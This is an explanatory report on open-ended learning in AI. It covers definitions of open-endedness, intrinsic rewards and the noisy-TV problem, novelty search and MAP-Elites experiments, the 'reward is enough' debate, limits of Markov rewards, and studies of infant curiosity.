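# Open-ended learning and externally specified objectives: what lets AI systems adapt to new environments

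## What are open-ended learning and externally specified objectives?

Open-ended learning is a field of artificial intelligence research on systems that keep acquiring new skills or producing new things, with no final task that completes the learning. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who argued that a human intellect can master an endless range of tasks, and that a machine could keep imitating that intellect only if it were open-ended too. Researchers in artificial life, who simulate evolution on computers, later took up the term because their simulations tended to stall, with the creatures settling into one form or cycling among a few.

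An externally specified objective is a reward, loss or success test that people set for the learner. Most AI systems train on one, and people usually choose the tasks and their order as well. Researchers disagree about whether this much specification limits how well the systems cope with environments they did not train in, and about how much of it is needed for safety and reliable performance.

### Learning from reward

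Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, which may be a game, a simulated landscape or the files on a computer, and picks an action. The environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, based on what the agent has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Sigaud and colleagues write a reinforcement learning problem as four items, ⟨O, A, T, R⟩: the possible observations, the possible actions, the transition rule that determines what the agent observes next, and the reward function. Engineers ordinarily supply all four before learning starts.

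The training distribution is the range of situations that the agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each. An agent may do well in training through memory alone, so researchers hold some tasks back for testing. These held-out tasks can expose a large gap between training and test performance. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that predicts the winner from a board position. When Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained this network on complete human games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. They then trained it for the same task on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, and the training and test errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

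A curriculum is the selection and order of the tasks a learner trains on. An engineer can write one by hand, or an algorithm can generate or reorder the tasks based on the learner's performance, which is called an automatic curriculum. Goals can also come from different sources. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish between agents that receive their goals from the environment, "autotelic" agents that generate their own, and "teachable" agents whose choice of goals other people or agents can influence.

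### Rewards that the learner computes for itself

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake, and extrinsic when the person does it for the outcome. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is a number that the program computes from the learner's own state, such as its surprise or its improvement, rather than from its success at an outside task.

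The simplest version rewards the agent for outcomes it didn't predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave their agents a second network that predicts what will follow each action, and used that network's prediction error as the reward. Such an agent seeks out places it knows poorly, and stops being rewarded for visiting a place once it can predict what happens there.

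This goes wrong when part of the environment is permanently unpredictable. The standard example is a television that shows random noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. No amount of experience helps the agent predict the next channel, so it can keep rewarding itself at the television without getting any further through the maze.

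According to the history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy, which dates from 1991, was to pay for errors that shrink over time. The usual name for that shrinkage is learning progress. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, give a formula for it that they credit to Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues. Slightly simplified, it is

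LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

where ē(t) is the learner's average error over a short recent window and ē(t − τ) is the same average τ steps earlier. Suppose the agent's average error at predicting how a ball bounces falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Its learning progress is 0.15. In front of the television the error was 0.90 and still is 0.90, so progress is zero and the television pays nothing. Nor does a task the agent has already mastered. A variant that takes the absolute value also responds when the error rises, which sends the agent back to things it is forgetting. The weak point, as *Subjective functions* (2025) notes, is that errors in raw sensory predictions can be very noisy. The averaging window is there to smooth this out.

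Even when a reward is called "intrinsic", people write its formula. They don't have to define success for each task, but they still decide that surprise or progress is worth pursuing.

### Novelty, learnability and the observer

The noisy television is also a problem for definitions of open-endedness, since it never shows the same picture twice, yet hardly anyone would call it open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude it by defining open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to learn.

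A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer sees them one by one and maintains a statistical model to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes an average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

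- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, if the observer's knowledge is fixed at any moment, every future artifact is followed by a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the observer predicts any future artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading the earlier papers helps with predicting the later ones.

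A television on which every pixel shows one of 256 grey levels at random is learnable for a while, because an observer who starts with a wrong guess about the pixels improves by watching. The best possible model treats all levels as equally likely, and under that model every pixel of every future frame carries exactly 8 bits of surprise. Later frames are therefore no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television does not meet the novelty condition.

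Suppose instead that somebody keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise. Each new channel can surprise the observer. But the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the error, and this time learnability fails.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In the paper's example, a system designs one aircraft after another. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge finds nothing new in them. The error measure ℓ matters as much as the observer because it determines which features of an artifact count as interesting. A research student, for example, tries to predict a paper's methods and ignores its fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ without knowledge of the system. They also allow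 for finite open-endedness, in which the artifacts remain both novel and learnable only up to some time horizon.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Sigaud and colleagues use a weaker definition, which doesn't require learnability. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, there is a later time at which the process generates something new from that observer's perspective. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that this definition admits trivial cases. For example, a naive observer would consider an agent open-ended if its goal is to count to N, for ever larger N. The definition of Hughes and colleagues would exclude this agent, because anyone who has grasped the rule can predict the next goal perfectly. Sigaud and colleagues suggest requiring either that new items be substantially or interestingly new, or that the process generate new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

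*TerraLingua* (2026) supports the worry about novelty alone. It studies simulated societies of language-model agents that leave written artifacts behind. Two of the experimental conditions had higher rates of novelty than the baseline but less complex artifacts (0.63 and 0.60 on a combined scale, against 0.68 for the baseline). The extra novelty was mostly noise, and later artifacts did not build on it.

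Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to both definitions because an agent could keep producing novel, learnable policies without getting better at anything. They propose a performance-based measure for a simple setting called a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment needed, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. A bandit with 1,024 actions is not open-ended, because 10 bits are enough to identify any one of them.

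Their example of an environment that does qualify is an endless row of switches. Turning on a switch adds a hidden value to the reward, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Turning on switches blindly loses reward, but about one in six has a positive value, so an agent that keeps finding out which ones do can keep earning more. An agent that confines itself to the first M switches hits a ceiling of M bits, while one that widens its range on a suitable schedule avoids that ceiling. The reward rule is the same for both agents, so the ceiling comes from fixing the range of options. This is a theorem about a very simple setting without changing states, and the designers still have to supply the schedule, so it proves only that a fixed reward function and open-ended improvement can coexist.

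Other researchers use stricter definitions. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish searching for solutions within a given frame of concepts and success criteria from changing the frame. They count a new concept only if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own description, and also lets the system solve some problems that it previously could not solve on the same search budget. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise reserves strong open-endedness for systems that alter the effective rules by which they reach future states. A program that only plays Go would meet neither standard, however inventive its play. From here on, this report uses "open-ended" as Hughes and colleagues define it.

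### What people can decide from outside

"External specification" sounds like a single thing that a system either has or lacks. People in fact make at least six separate decisions, and they can hand over some while keeping the rest:

- the space of possible tasks, meaning every environment, problem or goal the learner could ever meet;
- the order in which it meets them;
- the success test, such as a reward function, an answer key or a set of software tests;
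- the rule for what counts as interesting, which ranks tasks by how much they are worth trying (learning progress is one such rule);
- the filter on training data, which decides which experiences or self-generated tasks the learner trains on;
- the limits on action, meaning the moves, tools or forces available to it.

The table shows who makes each decision in four cases. The AlphaGo column follows Silver and colleagues. The columns for the robot and the language model describe common practice, though some projects differ.

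| Decision | AlphaGo | Legged robot on graded terrain | Language model trained on human-written problems | Child at play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space of tasks | People: the game of Go | Engineers: a set of slopes, steps and gaps | The people who write the problems | The child, within what the surroundings offer |
| Order | Set by self-play: opponents are the program's own earlier versions | Engineers define the grades; an algorithm may move the robot up or down | Developers, often by random shuffling | The child |
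| Success test | People: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Engineers: for example, speed and balance | Developers: answer keys or software tests | Mostly the child |
| What is interesting | No rule apart from winning | Usually no separate rule | Problem writers, through what they include | The child |
| Filter on data | People: 30 million positions from human games to start with, then games of self-play | Engineers | Developers | No clear counterpart |
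| Limits on action | People: legal moves only | Engineers, and the motors | Developers: tools and length of answers | Adults, and the child's own body |

Even a child's sense of what is interesting has an outside influence, because evolution has shaped the child's brain. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* presents the evolutionary argument that playful behaviour may exist because it builds knowledge and skills that later help with survival and reproduction.

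### AlphaGo's fixed reward

AlphaGo's designers made nearly every decision in the table themselves, including the success test. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and this rule never changed. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless present AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. The artifacts are the successive policies that training produces. They are novel to expert players because they win with moves that professionals would rarely choose. They are also learnable because people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying its play, though further training keeps producing policies that beat even those people. Training can do this under a constant reward because each version plays against earlier versions of itself, so winning keeps getting harder.

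Go is a finite game, and Silver and colleagues note that every game of this type has an optimal value function, which correctly evaluates each position under perfect play. A program that reached perfect play could no longer surprise anyone who kept studying it. Hughes and colleagues accept that an observer who already knew the optimal strategy would never find the program novel, and that an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. AlphaGo is therefore open-ended only for strong human players and only for a limited period, but this is enough to show that a fixed objective doesn't rule out open-endedness.

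The language models of 2024 also trained on a fixed objective, predicting text, but Hughes and colleagues judged that they were not open-ended because their training data was fixed. A model trained on a fixed dataset learns a fixed distribution, and an observer who can model that distribution eventually stops being surprised. The researchers added that this argument is weaker if the model is regularly retrained on new data or its context keeps changing.

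Letting a system set its own tasks does not remove the limits either. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) write in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because architecture, objectives and environment constrain every system. They let an agent built on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, propose its own tasks and keep notes in a file between runs. When left alone, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a temperature converter, which are all common exercises in such models' training data. If it failed to record a finished task, it often set itself the same one again. A stronger model might well choose more varied tasks, but its choices would still start from its training data and from the instruction to be curious, which people wrote.

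### Three kinds of adaptation

Adaptation here means performing well in an environment that the agent did not encounter in training. Researchers use the word for three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. Immediate ("zero-shot") adaptation is success on the first attempt. In adaptation after a few tries ("few-shot"), the agent uses what it observes in its early attempts, usually without any change to the network's weights. Adaptation after further training does change the weights, and can be measured by how much training the new task requires.

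Claims about open-ended learning draw on all three. Hughes and colleagues say that AdA, a DeepMind agent trained with an automatic curriculum, gained both zero-shot and few-shot abilities on held-out environments. Burda and colleagues cite evidence that agents learn a new task in a new environment much faster if they first explore using only intrinsic reward. This is adaptation after further training, so an agent could do well on that measure and still fail at its first attempt.

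The source of the test tasks also matters. Sigaud and colleagues discuss a proposal by Emilio Cartoni and Gianluca Baldassarre in which an agent first spends a long period in an environment without rewards or goals, then faces tasks drawn at random from the same environment. Researchers can then compare agents that followed quite different curricula. But the tasks still come from an environment the designers built, so a good score isn't evidence of how an agent would perform outside it.

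Even within such a space, an open-ended system can leave large areas unexplored, because its output can be novel and learnable without covering the whole space. Hughes and colleagues point to a study in which an adversarial search found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat re-implementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. The rules and the winning condition were the same as in training, and only the opponent's style of play was unfamiliar.

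## Why might a fixed objective limit what a system can learn?

Critics of fixed objectives make three separate claims, and readers often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

- A fixed goal can mislead the search for it, because the measure of progress points the wrong way. Experiments with a method called novelty search support this claim.
- A fixed reward may be unable to express the task that people have in mind. The support comes from theorems about reward functions.
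- A fixed set of tasks runs out, and the learner then has nothing new to learn from. The support comes from arguments about fixed datasets and from simulated worlds that stopped producing anything new.

A system can have one of these problems without the others. For example, the exit of a maze is easy to specify, but a robot that always tries to get closer to it may get stuck behind a wall.

### Deception and stepping stones

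The best-known argument that goals mislead comes from evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them with a fitness function that usually measures closeness to the goal, and makes altered copies of the best ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a function often doesn't reward the "stepping stones", the intermediate solutions that lead to the goal. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the fitness score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

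A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which looks like getting more stuck. A program that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject this necessary first step.

Engineers often deal with deception by writing a series of easier goals, but they must already know which intermediate steps lead to the final one. Lehman and Stanley expect these steps to become harder to identify as goals become more ambitious. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument to science and invention. One of its main examples is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face, and a visitor who wanted a car would have had no reason to choose that face.

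### How novelty search works

Novelty search drops the measure of progress and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour. In a maze, this can simply be the place where the robot stopped.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The novelty score of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]. Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours, and the researcher chooses both k and the distance measure.
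3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Let the highest scorers reproduce, with random changes, and repeat.
5. Stop when a candidate happens to meet the goal.

Suppose that k is 2, that distance is measured as squared distance, and that earlier robots stopped at (9, 0), (10, 2) and (0, 4). A robot that stops at (10, 0) has its two nearest neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, so its novelty is 2.5. A robot that stops at (0, 10) has its two nearest at 36 and 164, so its novelty is 100. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if it is further from the exit.

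Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Simple behaviours therefore tend to come before complicated ones. A two-legged robot can at first be rewarded for falling over in different ways, but once it has used those up, it has to stay upright to do anything new.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot had six distance sensors and four sensors that indicated the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved the network that steered it. The first score, fitness, rose as the robot's final position got closer to the goal in a straight line. The second measured the novelty of the final position, and the third was random. All other settings were identical. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the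 goal, and each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations. Both mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. In the harder maze, the search had to pass through robots with much lower fitness before it could find one that succeeded.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

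In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and goal-directed search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring robots at random.

Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the counts are weak evidence of how common deception is. But *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* reports that novelty search also did better than goal-directed search on a wide variety of randomly generated problems. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports the same pattern in new mazes. In the most deceptive of these, goal-directed search succeeded in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and surprise search, which rewards departures from a predicted trend in behaviour, in 67. Lehman and Stanley also found an advantage outside mazes, when they evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that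 had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the novelty-driven controllers averaged 4.04 metres and the goal-directed ones 2.88.

The goal-directed search failed in the hard maze because it was scored by straight-line distance to the exit. A score based on the remaining length of the route would have led it to the exit, but computing that score requires having already solved the maze. Novelty search still relied on a success test written by people to determine when to stop. The experiment is therefore an argument against using closeness to the goal as a guide, but not against having a goal.

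### What counts as different

Novelty search also needs a person to decide which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, has to suit the problem. They described each robot by its final position, which built in the knowledge that position is what matters in a maze. When they used the fitness score instead, all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, and successes in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. A coarse description did less damage as long as it distinguished distant places. With only 16 distinguishable squares, novelty search still solved the maze but took about three times as many evaluations.

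Another objection is that novelty search gets lost in large spaces. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the maze's outer walls, so that the robot could leave the maze and travel endlessly across empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2, which is not significantly different. Outside the maze, a robot could score as novel by heading in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about walls.

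In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a 400-number description, and performance did not drop significantly. The number of dimensions alone therefore did not cause the trouble. Novelty search seems to fail when the environment offers a lot of easy novelty unrelated to the problem. The noisy television is an extreme case, and Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) list it among the weaknesses of novelty search in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*.

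### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods bring performance back into the search, but each candidate competes only with others of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple one, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features form a grid. The algorithm generates some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the fastest in any cell. It then repeats a short cycle:

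1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the design in it.
2. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, and otherwise discard it.

The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

Keeping the fastest robot in each cell protects stepping stones from early elimination. A slow, tall robot survives as long as no other robot in its cell is faster, and an altered copy of it may become the best in a distant cell. Mouret and Clune call this move between cells goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than a separate search for each cell did. The grid also limits aimless wandering, because a robot that strays further and further from a maze can fill only the cells the user defined.

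Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, notes that MAP-Elites needs a great many fitness evaluations. If each feature has ten divisions, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, so users have to choose a few features carefully. MAP-Elites therefore relies on people to keep the space small and to decide what counts as interesting.

The finished map can help a system adapt. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) mentions robot controllers that cope with damage. A robot with a broken leg can try other gaits from its map, which is much quicker than learning to walk again. The same kind of map can also locate weaknesses. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, divided a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by ball position and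 searched them for situations in which a trained program played badly. Later systems such as POET apply the idea of stepping stones to training environments as well as agents. However, Momennejad and Raileanu object that such systems reuse whole skills and rarely break them into parts they could recombine.

### The case that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends nearly the opposite view. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving one purpose, maximising reward in an environment.

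The argument depends on a rich environment. Suppose a squirrel's only reward is relief from hunger. In a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead rivals who are watching. Nobody has to specify a separate goal for perception, memory or social intelligence, because in the forest each one helps the squirrel get food. Silver and colleagues add that many other rewards, such as avoiding pain or surviving longer, would require much the same abilities, so the exact choice of reward may matter little.

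Silver and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward for winning. The paper's other examples are chess, Atari games and robotic grasping, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these are far narrower than the environments animals face. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reviewer complains that the thesis is too vague to mean much and rests on repeated assertion. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation fails to explain many intelligent activities, and traces the idea to radical behaviourism and the economic model of humans as self-interested maximisers.

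The thesis also moves much of the specification from the reward to the environment. If the squirrel lived in a box with a lever that released nuts, it would need to do little more than press the lever to satisfy its hunger. The designer of an artificial agent's environment therefore decides which abilities the agent needs to earn a simple reward.

Silver and colleagues' argument conflicts with Lehman and Stanley's less than the titles suggest. In the hard maze, a robot that reached the goal would have had the highest fitness, so a perfect maximiser would have solved the maze, but the search rarely found such a robot. Silver and colleagues discuss what abilities an agent would need to maximise reward well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They give no guarantee of how much experience learning would take. They also accept that someone could construct environments in which learning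 fails, and deception is one cause of such failure.

### From one reward to rewards that adapt

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) restated the argument for agents that learn mainly by acting in the world. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from their simulated strength. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it.

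Silver and Sutton repeat the argument that a single signal may be enough for broad intelligence, but acknowledge that it seems users couldn't direct an agent with only one fixed signal towards their own goals. They suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would combine heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction then adjusts how the network selects and combines signals. The top-level aim of satisfying the user stays fixed, while the reward that drives day-to-day learning changes.

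Silver's new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

### Tasks that a reward cannot express

*Reward is enough* distinguishes its thesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising total reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the reward hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered Markov rewards, the standard form in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

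In one of their examples, restated here with rooms and buttons in place of abstract states and actions, a robot walks back and forth between rooms A and B and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its owner wants it to press a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which goes where, so the acceptable policies are red in A with blue in B, and blue in A with red in B.

A Markov reward can attach a number to each button in each room. The robot visits the same rooms whatever it presses, so the value V of a policy is one amount for its choice in A plus another for its choice in B. It follows that

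V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

because both sides add up the same four amounts. If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the owner's wish.

Abel and colleagues proved that such cases exist for three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual courses of events. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a reward can express three classes of task. These involve several objectives, attitudes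 to risk, or "modal" requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

The robot's owner can easily fix this by including the last button pressed in the robot's state and rewarding a change of colour. The objective would still be fixed and specified from outside, so the theorem shows a limit of one format for objectives. Abel and colleagues chose that format partly because rewards that depend on the whole history become very hard to learn from as the history grows. They also set aside how a reward affects the learning process, so their results don't address deception.

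They also show that some tasks can be expressed with a different reward in each of several environments, but not with a single reward across all of them. A designer who writes a reward for the training environment therefore can't assume that it will still describe the task in another environment.

### One number for several goals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to compressing several goals into a single number, or scalar. They accept that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, including knowledge and imitation. But an agent usually must balance several aims, and Silver and colleagues' solution, combining those aims in a weighted sum, can rule out reasonable compromises.

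Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the first scores 10w, the second 10(1 − w) and the third always 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy, even if people want it. Vamplew and colleagues add that, in general, a scalar cannot represent a strict order of priority in which no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. If the list of options is finite, however, a large enough weight on safety is enough to enforce that priority.

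One argument for giving an agent a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each aim, is that it helps when goals change. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed learns nothing about which routes save energy. If it also receives an energy score, it can learn about those routes while still driving fast, and switch to them almost immediately when its owner's priorities change. This helps the robot adapt to a new goal rather than a new environment, and it works only for aims that someone thought to measure. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, which recombines many measured signals, partly answers this objection to a single reward.

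Both sides can appeal to natural evolution. Vamplew and colleagues describe it as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, but note that the animals it produced have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the need for company. Lehman and Stanley describe evolution as a search with no final objective, in which new forms can accumulate as long as the organisms that have them reproduce.

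### When the tasks run out

Even when a reward expresses the task perfectly and never misleads, an agent can stop learning from it once it has mastered every available task. Silver and Sutton argue that an improving agent will soon outgrow any static procedure for generating training data, so the data has to improve along with the agent. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker's test of a valid proof stayed the same throughout. This fixed test did not limit what AlphaProof could learn, but a fixed range of problems would have, as with Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches.

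Removing the objective doesn't solve this problem. Lehman and Stanley review artificial worlds such as Tierra, in which small programs compete for computing resources and have no goal beyond survival and replication. Tierra produced parasites, and then programs that were immune to them, but it and similar systems eventually produced little that was new. Innovation also appeared to slow in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology whose creatures came to flock and forage without instructions.

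Self-play kept giving AlphaGo harder opponents, but Lehman and Stanley list several ways competition between learners can fail. Both sides may settle for mediocre strategies or cycle through the same ones, or one side may become so strong that the other no longer learns from losing. New tasks therefore have to stay within the learner's reach.

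## What do children learn when nobody sets them a task?

Before they start school, children learn a great deal about objects, people and their own bodies. Adults teach them some of it, and infants seem to start with a few expectations about how objects behave, but much of the learning happens while nobody is instructing them. This has inspired engineers who build self-directed learning systems. Many experiments show that children explore when nobody rewards them, but far fewer test whether this exploration helps them adapt to new situations later.

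### What infants choose to watch

A baby who can't yet crawl can still look away from something dull. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, used this to find out how much surprise infants prefer. They showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes that opened and closed repeatedly. The chance that a box revealed a toy when it opened varied between boxes, from never to always. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for more than a second.

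Kidd and colleagues measured surprise with a statistical model that counts past events and estimates the probability p of each next one. The surprise of an event is −log₂ p, in bits. If the toy has appeared ten times in a row, the model gives an eleventh appearance a probability of 11/12, or 0.13 bits of surprise. An empty box would carry 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of roughly 42%. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, found the same U-shaped curve. The effect in the first experiment was small, and Kidd and colleagues left open whether the preference for moderate surprise helps infants learn.

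An infant who prefers moderate surprise could still get stuck watching the random noise on a television. A toy that appears at random half the time gives about 1 bit of surprise at every showing, even after the infants have nothing left to learn about it, and that is close to the level they prefer.

Poli and colleagues separated surprise from learning in a 2020 experiment with 50 eight-month-olds. de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, describe the design. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then reappeared in one of four places. In each sequence it favoured one place, where it turned up 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. For every appearance, the researchers calculated the information gain, meaning how far the event shifts an ideal observer's probabilities. The formula is

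D = Σ q log₂(q/p)

where p is the old probability of each place, q is the new one, and the sum runs over all four places.

Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the four places a probability of 25%. The shape appears at the top left, so the observer raises that place to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each. The surprise is 2 bits and the information gain is 0.078 bits. If the shape appears at the top left nine more times and then somewhere else, the surprise under a simple counting rule is 3.8 bits. But the information gain is only 0.034 bits, because the observer now has plenty of evidence and the odd event changes its probabilities less.

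Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or overall predictability did. Infants tended to look away once they had little left to learn from a sequence, much as an agent rewarded for learning progress would.

Infants who watch a screen in this way direct their own attention without a reward. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* comes a little closer to adaptation. It describes a task with many sequences in which the early items were always the most informative. Infants who learned this pattern could give less weight to the later items of a new sequence, and according to the title, they did. This was adaptation within a very narrow range, because the researchers had built the same structure into the new sequences.

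### Objects that seem to break the laws of physics

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some infants saw a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy had either stopped at a wall or apparently passed through it. Others saw a toy go behind one screen and then saw it revealed either there or behind a different screen. All the infants had ten seconds to look at the outcome, so those who saw an impossible event did not get a longer look at the toy.

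The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a sound, such as a squeak. To test whether infants had linked the toy to the sound, the experimenter moved the toy alongside a new object and played the sound again. Infants who had seen an impossible event looked more towards the toy than they had in silence, while those who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of having learned the link.

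Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. When the experimenter played an unfamiliar sound at the test, infants did not look more at the surprising toy, so they weren't just staring at it. When the experimenter taught them about a new object straight after an impossible event, they did not learn its sound, so the surprise helped them learn only about the object that had caused it.

In the last experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy from the event and a new one. Those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy from it. Infants who had seen the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover in mid-air tended to drop it. There were only ten infants in each group, and the result for dropping fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

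These experiments show that children explore without reward and learn better after a surprise, but they don't show whether the exploration leads to the learning. An adult chose what infants learned about the squeaky toy, and nobody measured what infants learned when they chose to bang or drop a toy.

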